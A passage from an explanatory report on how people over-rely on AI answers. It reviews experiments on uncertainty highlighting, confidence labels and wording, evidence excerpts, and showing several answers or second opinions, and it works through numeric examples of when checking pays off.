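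One group saw plain advice. A second saw the advice with the less certain words in red or pink, and a third saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A fourth got reasoning that pointed towards an answer without stating it.

The table shows what the rates from the logic questions would mean for 100 right and 100 wrong pieces of advice, all of which contradict the person's first answer.

| | Plain advice | Highlighting | Reminder to verify |
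|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66 | 52 | 71 |
| Right advice rejected | 34 | 48 | 29 |
| Wrong advice followed | 56 | 38 | 44 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 44 | 62 | 56 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 110 | 114 | 127 |

When half of the 200 pieces of advice are wrong, highlighting prevents 18 cases of overreliance but makes people reject 14 more pieces of correct advice, a net gain of only four correct decisions. If 180 of the 200 pieces were correct, highlighting would lower the number of correct decisions from about 128 to 106. At these rates, highlighting increases correct decisions only when less than about 56% of the advice is correct.

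The drop from 66 to 52 could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the rise in wrong advice rejected was statistically significant. The bean-jar estimates are stronger evidence that highlighting can discourage people from taking good advice. When GPT-4o's estimate was better than their own, people adopted it almost completely 47% of the time without highlighting and 30% of the time with it, a significant difference.

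Readers may also misunderstand the colours. The highlighting marked words the model had given a low probability, and a word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the facts. For example, a model might assign a high probability to nine as a shop's opening time but similar probabilities to "opens" and "starts trading". A reader who sees the verb in red could easily doubt the opening time.

On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. When Bo and colleagues analyzed each group separately, this difference was significant only in the group with highlighting. That doesn't prove that highlighting made the problem worse, because they didn't report directly testing whether the difference was larger with highlighting than in the other groups.

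The reminder to verify significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice on the logic questions, but not on the bean estimates. There were only two questions of each kind, so this difference may depend on the particular questions. The researchers also warn that people who see the same reminder on every answer may learn to ignore it.

### Confidence in the wording

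An assistant can also express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The effect depended on the exact phrasing.

Without phrases that signal uncertainty, readers often misjudge how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants only a question and a model's written answer and explanation, then asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's own probability for its answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option relative to the others.

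Readers tended to overestimate the accuracy of the model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between readers and models. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely their confidence matches the answers' true accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. User B had 80% confidence in every answer, so that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

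How the researchers picked the questions partly explains the overestimates. They wanted examples across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers used to better performance would expect too much.

A second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer even when the extra text didn't make it more accurate. A search engine that expanded its summaries could therefore gain trust without improving its answers.

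Matching the wording to the model's probability narrowed both gaps. Explanations that opened with doubt when the probability was low, and with assurance when it was high, gave readers some of the information that the usual fluent text left out. This is more promising than a general warning because it varies from answer to answer. But if a model assigns a high probability to a false answer, the matching words will make the error more convincing.

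In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when signals of confidence are unrelated to accuracy. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

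Some screenshots also had a high or low confidence label, a figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, or sources with confident or doubtful wording. The researchers assigned these signals without regard to whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated right answers as slightly more accurate than wrong ones, 3.78 compared with 3.63. The difference between answers with high-confidence signals and those with low-confidence signals was just as large, 3.77 compared with 3.62.

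The signals had about the same effect whether an answer was right or wrong, so people seem to have accepted them more or less at face value. If so, a label that usually appeared on right answers could improve calibration slightly, while an unreliable one would change how much people trust answers without improving calibration. The experiment measured perceptions, so it can't show how many people would have taken the wrong dose.

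The differences between the types of signal disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Trust then rose after right answers and fell sharply after wrong ones. It fell most when the chatbot had signalled high confidence in a wrong answer, which gives companies a reason to use such signals cautiously.

Warren and colleagues had also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what "85% confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. Confidence scores were supposed to encourage users to check answers, but one user thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

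### Putting the evidence beside the answer

The interviewees tended to prefer excerpts from sources to bare links, because an excerpt shows which passage is supposed to support the claim. In the checking rule, a quoted passage lowers c, the effort a check takes. It can also raise d, because readers no longer have to search a long page for the relevant sentence.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by a different team with the same lead author, made checking easier in this way. In it, 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it takes to build. They could open two short documents in the same window, each with one click. They could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

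Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 38 percentage points before rounding. In the experiment with Theta, most people never opened a link, and the largest such gap was about five points.

The result can't be attributed to the documents alone, because there was no comparison group without them. The claims were also different, and people used the certainty score that the system displayed. The option to do more research gave them an easy way to express doubt, whereas Theta's users had to commit to an answer.

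The procedure may also have encouraged people to look at the documents, which were part of a paid task and which the instructions described as reasonably reliable. But in early trials, people had focused on the documents so much that they neglected the AI's verdict, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to it. Easy access to evidence does seem to get people to read it, at least when they are being paid to judge claims for half an hour.

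Written explanations made people less likely to open every document. Among those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% did so, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw an explanation. But the explanations had no detectable effect on how often people used wrong verdicts. Access to the documents may have prevented the overreliance that explanations caused in the experiment with Theta, but confirming this would require a comparison group without documents, which the study didn't include.

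A related design links a chatbot's statements about a dataset to the analysis steps behind them, shown in a small window. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that, compared with no explanation, these links tended to make correct statements seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. For incorrect statements, the links also worked better than showing the computer code, perhaps because the steps were easier to follow. The results are accuracy ratings, so they don't show whether people would have acted on fewer errors.

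Excerpts also have weaknesses. The documents in *Show me the evidence* didn't name their sources, and some participants looked for statistics as a sign that a passage was reliable, though false passages can contain statistics too. Excerpts don't protect readers from errors in the source either. In the 2022 medical experiment, most people who saw a wrong featured snippet ended up with the wrong answer.

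## Experiments that show users several answers

Since an excerpt can't reveal an error in its own source, a search engine or assistant could also show a second answer to the same question. If the question has one right answer and the two conflict, the reader knows that at least one is wrong. If they agree, that is weaker evidence that they are right than it might seem, because a system can make the same mistake twice.

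### How many errors a second answer exposes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It always gets 80 of them right. On 8 it always gives the same wrong answer, and on the other 12 it is right half the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Someone who sees one answer to each question will, on average, see 86 right answers and 14 wrong ones.

Now suppose the person asks each question twice. On the 12 unstable questions, both answers will be right 3 times, both wrong 3 times, and the two will differ 6 times. The first answer is wrong in half of those 6 cases, so the second answer exposes only 3 of the 14 errors. The answers agree in the other 94 pairs, and 83 of those pairs (88%) are right. Agreement therefore raises the chance that an answer is right by only two percentage points.

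Asking more often helps a little more.

| Answers to each question | Questions with any disagreement | First-answer errors exposed (out of 14) | Right when all answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 86% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 88% |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | 91% |

By the tenth answer, nearly every unstable question has produced a disagreement. The 8 fixed errors never produce one, so the last column can't rise above 91%. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either, because on the unstable questions it is as likely to be wrong as right.

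The benefit depends heavily on whether errors repeat. In every row of the next table, the model is right 86% of the time and the person sees two answers.

| Where the 14 errors come from | Pairs that disagree | First-answer errors exposed | Right when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 questions that are always wrong | 0 | 0 | 86% |
| 8 always wrong, 12 unstable | 6 | 3 | 88% |
| 28 unstable, none always wrong | 14 | 7 | 92% |
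| A 14% chance of error on every question, every time | 24 | 12 | 97% |

In the top row, a second answer is a waste of time. In the bottom row, it exposes most of the errors.

Even a disagreement is useful only if it changes what the reader does. In the nearby pharmacy example, a wasted trip took 20 minutes, and a check took 2 minutes and caught 80% of errors. If single answers are right 86% of the time, a check saves an average of 2.2 minutes, which makes it barely worth the 2 minutes it takes. Over 100 questions, the person spends 200 minutes checking and loses 56 to errors that the checks miss, for a total of 256.

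With two answers and the original mix of errors, the person should check only the 6 disagreements, because checking a pair that agrees would take 2 minutes and save only 1.9. The total falls to 244 minutes, a saving of about 7 seconds per question, so anyone who needs longer than that to read the second answer would be better off without it. If the errors were as random as in the bottom row, the saving would be more than a minute per question.

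A mistake about the distant pharmacy wastes an hour. With the original mix, checking is worthwhile even when the two answers agree, so the second answer doesn't affect the decision to check.

### Asking again, asking another model or finding another source

Current models sometimes get a question wrong on one try and right on another. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and variant. All five scored 100% when they needed to be right on only one of several tries.

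So these models could do the tasks but didn't do them every time, and a second try can expose that kind of failure. But Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong within four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in perceiving images. A false fact that a model has learned from many web pages may be much more likely to come up again on a second try. The strict measure also combines repeats with variants, so it doesn't show how many errors a user would discover by asking the same question again.

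Rewording the question may expose more than repeating it, as it did with Google's snippets about reptiles.

A different model may have different fixed errors. If a second model got 5 of the first one's 8 fixed errors right, comparing their answers would expose 5 mistakes that repeatedly asking the first model could not. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that answers vary more between models than within one. It put questions of outlook to eight models several times. On average, a model's answers differed from each other 13% of the time and from other models' answers 22% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the first figure was only 5%, so asking it twice would rarely produce a different answer.

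These were not factual questions, though, and more disagreement doesn't necessarily expose more errors. Systems can also share a weakness, as the nine Chinese search and AI systems did on questions whose correct answer was "no". Someone who asked three of them about a treatment that doesn't work might well get three wrong answers.

Two models from different companies can also repeat the same error if they search the web and rely on the same page, as they could have with the parenting site's claim about salmonella in pregnancy. Advice from an obstetrician or an official health service would have been a better second answer because it didn't depend on that page.

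A cheaper method is to ask one model for several candidate answers at once, with a probability for each. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews earlier tests of this method, which had mixed results. When GPT-4 gave four candidates instead of one, its stated probabilities matched its accuracy better on two sets of questions and worse on a third. Another study found that the candidates' probabilities often added up to more than 100%. These tests measured the models' calibration, but users might interpret the same list quite differently.

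### One, two or three passages

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) examines what people do with conflicting answers. The researchers asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. ChatGPT's answer varied between the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct, and Germany. In a pilot study, only about 20% of people answered correctly.

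The researchers had first examined how ChatGPT's answers vary, using the free GPT-3.5 version in September 2023. They asked it 20 questions, then repeated each question, reworded it, or asked whether the answer was correct. Some pairs of answers differed in their main point and others only in their details, but most often the second answer paraphrased the first. Someone who asks twice may therefore spend the extra time reading the same answer reworded.

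For the main experiment, the researchers edited one passage in favour of each country, kept both under 180 words, and made paraphrased copies. Each person read one, two or three passages from a fictional assistant called Infomigo. The researchers tested all 14 possible sequences of right and wrong passages, with 18 people for each.

Participants gave their own answer before reading. Afterwards they answered three questions: one about which country had the most laureates, one about a detail that the passages worded differently, and one about a detail that was the same in all of them. They also rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. They could not search for more information.

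Conflicting passages lowered the AI's rating by about 0.16 of a standard deviation, and the effect was significant for both two and three passages. One participant wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Others thought the reasoning was sound even though the conclusions differed. Some thought conflicting information had confused the AI, but a language model can produce different answers simply because it picks its words partly at random.

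Conflict also raised comprehension scores, by about 0.13 of a standard deviation. The effect was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Lee and colleagues suggest that conflict made people read more carefully, but that a third passage gave them too much to read and encouraged them to skim and count how many passages gave each answer. One person who read three passages was confident "because Germany came out twice".

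The evidence for the comprehension result is weaker than for the rating result. People who saw consistent passages and people who saw conflicting ones had about the same average scores, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were correct. Only 36 people saw two passages that conflicted.

The score also mixed understanding with accuracy. Someone who read a single passage about Germany, understood it and answered "Germany" lost a mark. This makes the score more relevant to overreliance but less relevant to reading comprehension.

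The order of the passages also mattered, and people did worse on the main question when a wrong one came first. Showing several answers doesn't remove the advantage of the top position, because one answer still has to come first.

### Following the majority, right or wrong

The clearest evidence on reliance comes from people whose first answer differed from the AI's. The table adds up the researchers' counts of how many switched to the AI's answer, or to the majority answer when the passages split two to one.

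| | AI or majority was right | AI or majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passages all agreed | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 18 of 19 switched (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 switched (71%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

The top row includes people who saw only one passage. Without them, the figures are 25 of 26 and 15 of 16, so nearly everyone who saw two or three passages that agreed was persuaded, whether the passages were right or wrong. Conflicting pairs have no equivalent figures because neither answer had a majority.

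A dissenting passage reduced reliance by about a quarter in both columns. The second drop is based on so few people that it isn't quite statistically significant, and the true rate could be well above or below 69%. People seem to have become less willing to follow the AI in general, and nothing in the table suggests that they used the disagreement to work out which answer was right.

That can still improve calibration across many questions, if the answers disagree more often when the AI is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example with three answers per question, all three agree on 91 questions, and about 90% of those answers are right. On the other 9, the majority is right only half the time. Even a reader who can't tell which individual answers are right will do better by trusting the unanimous ones more.

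If people accept 95% of the unanimous answers and 70% of the majority answers, roughly as they did here, they will accept about 94% of the right answers and 87% of the wrong ones. With a single answer, they would accept 95% of both. The gap between 94% and 87% is small because all three answers agree on most of the errors in the example.

If disagreement between answers were unrelated to their accuracy, it would reduce reliance on right and wrong answers equally, and calibration wouldn't improve. The researchers built this condition into the experiment by using every combination of right and wrong passages equally often. The experiment therefore shows how people react to disagreement, but whether that reaction helps them depends on the model they are using.

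Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate models with accuracies between 50% and 98%. Showing users two passages improved comprehension at every accuracy level, and the improvement grew as accuracy rose. Showing three passages reduced comprehension, but this effect shrank to nothing as accuracy approached 100%.

They advise showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. This seems to conflict with their own simulation, in which a second passage helped most with the most accurate models. They argue that with such a model, a second answer mostly adds a risk of learning something false. The evidence for the 90% threshold is also limited, because the simulation is based entirely on data from 252 people and one question. And a model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time on some kinds of question,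 where a second answer would be more useful.

### Ten answers at once

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed people up to ten answers. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question in three formats: a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colours. Afterwards they rated the workload, their trust in the AI and how human it seemed.

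The format had no significant effect on any of these ratings. With so few people, the study could have missed a sizeable effect, and it didn't measure whether anyone adopted a wrong answer. Surprisingly, ten answers didn't feel like noticeably more work than one. Swoopes and colleagues suspect that participants may not have read all ten thoroughly. Participants had up to two minutes for one answer and up to four for ten.

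In the interviews, people interpreted differing answers from the AI in different ways. One participant, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the AI "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who saw varying answers about who invented the light bulb, thought the variety made the AI seem knowledgeable, "whether some of the facts are true or not".

Agreement persuaded participants more consistently. One who saw ten answers that all agreed on whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought the consistency meant that the AI might be using a reliable database. The answers were right in this case, but a model that always made the same mistake would give the same impression.

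A reader who chose the most common answer to the logic puzzle would be wrong but somewhat confident. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs, so only Clarissa can have an elder brother. In the paper's example of ten answers, eight begin by naming Keira and two name Clarissa.

Reading the answers closely would help more than counting them. Several that name Keira then explain that her brother must be younger, and one ends by naming Clarissa. As in the experiment with Theta, readers who notice a contradiction within a response can take it as a warning. With ten answers, they have more chances to find one but ten times as much text to search.

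### Second opinions on film reviews

The largest experiments on second opinions involved one-word judgements instead of written answers. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) recruited people through a website for small paid tasks and asked them to decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model gave its own verdict on each review and was right on 15. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy.

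In the first experiment, with 428 people, some saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw another worker's verdict on every review. The researchers had collected these verdicts in advance from workers who agreed with the AI often (77% of the time), about half the time, or seldom (30%).

All three kinds of second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. With the workers who agreed most often, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and rejection of correct advice rose by 6. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The researchers' tests treated each person's 20 decisions as independent, but a second analysis that allowed for differences between people showed the same pattern.

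When the other worker disagreed, people became less likely to follow the AI, and by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. The two-against-one passages showed the same pattern.

The second opinion gained twelve points on wrong verdicts and lost six on right ones, but right verdicts are usually much more common. At those rates, it would increase the number of correct decisions only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that is right 91% of the time, the second opinion would lead to between four and five more mistakes per 100 decisions. Highlighting uncertain words had a similar drawback.

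The second opinions were not very good, though. The workers' own accuracy can be calculated from how often they agreed with the AI's right and wrong verdicts. It was about 72% for those who agreed most, 52% for the middle group and 42% for those who agreed least, compared with 75% for the AI. The third group did worse than guessing. A better adviser would have disagreed less often when the AI was right, so these experiments don't rule out a benefit from a more accurate second opinion.

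Participants also seem to have read very little. The 20 reviews were 280 to 300 words each, or nearly 6,000 words in total, but the median time for the whole first experiment was 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would require more than 30 words a second, several times faster than people normally read. Many participants must have glanced at each review and relied mostly on the verdicts. Some people probably treat AI answers the same way, but the results provide little evidence about what a careful reader would do with a second opinion.

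The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of a second opinion mattered. The researchers attributed the same verdicts either to another worker or to another AI model, and the label made no detectable difference to how people used them. In two of the four groups with second opinions, participants were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the first AI's verdict. The second opinions all came from people, so the experiment does not show what would happen with answers from a real second model.

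### A second opinion on request

If people have some sense of when an AI is wrong, it might be better to let them ask for a second opinion than to show one every time. Lu and colleagues tested this in a third experiment with 336 people, some of whom could click a button to see another worker's verdict.

Only 31 people (34%) in the group with agreeable advisers and 44 (39%) in the group with disagreeable ones clicked even once. Those who did clicked slightly more often when the AI was wrong. In the first group, they clicked for 51% of the wrong verdicts and 47% of the right ones, and in the second, for 43% and 37%. Overall, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

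Simply having the button didn't improve accuracy. Among all participants, including those who never clicked it, people with the button rejected significantly more correct verdicts than people without it, and their overreliance was not significantly lower.

Lu and colleagues matched each of the 31 people who asked agreeable advisers with a similar person who didn't have that option. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their matches, and didn't reject significantly more of its correct ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, but that difference could be due to chance.

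That is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but also one of the weakest. The people who clicked had less education and knew less about programming than those who didn't, and matching can only adjust for characteristics the researchers recorded. People who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful to begin with. Overreliance also fell among the 44 people who asked disagreeable advisers, but they rejected more correct verdicts.

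A button for a second answer is also unlikely to help people who don't know they need one. The shoppers who never questioned the wrong cargo figure would have had no obvious reason to press it.

### Several answers in real products

In 2018, Google planned to show more than one snippet for some searches. If someone asked whether reptiles make good pets, a snippet on each side would at least show that people disagree. Google's Bard, the chat assistant since renamed Gemini, could return three responses to one prompt. Swoopes and colleagues describe it as an exception among commercial assistants, which typically gave one. Comparing three responses from the same model can reveal only errors that vary between them.

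When an AI Overview appears with a snippet, the reader also gets two answers. But the page shows them as separate features and doesn't flag any conflict between them, so a hurried reader could read the first and miss the second.

Showing opposing answers can create false balance by giving a weak answer the same prominence as a strong one. In the 2022 medical experiment, people who saw evenly divided results with no snippet became more confident but no more accurate, although the medical reviews clearly favoured one answer.

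Lee and colleagues suggest showing the two most common answers along with the percentage of responses that gave each one. That would stop a rare answer from looking as common as the other. But the percentage measures how consistent the model is, not how likely it is to be right. For the puzzle about the elder brother, this display would have shown 80% for Keira.

Showing several answers is easier to justify when users want advice. The students who asked Swoopes and colleagues' AI about work-life balance were more accepting of different suggestions, since exercise and shorter hours can both be good ideas. A traveller might benefit from seeing several ways to deal with jet lag. But if the traveller asks whether a drug is safe to take with melatonin, a second answer that merely sounds different could do harm.

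The time it takes to read more text is a bigger obstacle for ordinary questions. A 180-word passage takes about 45 seconds to read at a normal speed, while a second answer saved only 7 seconds in the pharmacy example. A system could avoid most of this extra reading by comparing answers itself and showing a second one only when the main points conflict. In the example, the reader would then see two answers for 6 questions instead of 100. Google's check on snippet callouts already works partly this way. However, a reader who learns that the system flags conflicts may take the absence of a flag as proof that the answer is correct.

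Seeing several answers also makes it easier for users to keep a mistaken belief. One participant in the Nobel experiment felt encouraged because one of two conflicting passages agreed with their earlier answer. A student who saw ten pieces of advice said, "I can always find some information that I really approve of", and gave this as a reason to trust the AI more.

On one of the unstable questions in the example, a person who already believes the wrong answer has a 50% chance of finding support for it in a single response. The chance rises to 75% with two responses and to over 99% with ten. The chance of seeing the right answer rises by the same amount, so what the person ends up believing depends on how willing they are to consider that answer.
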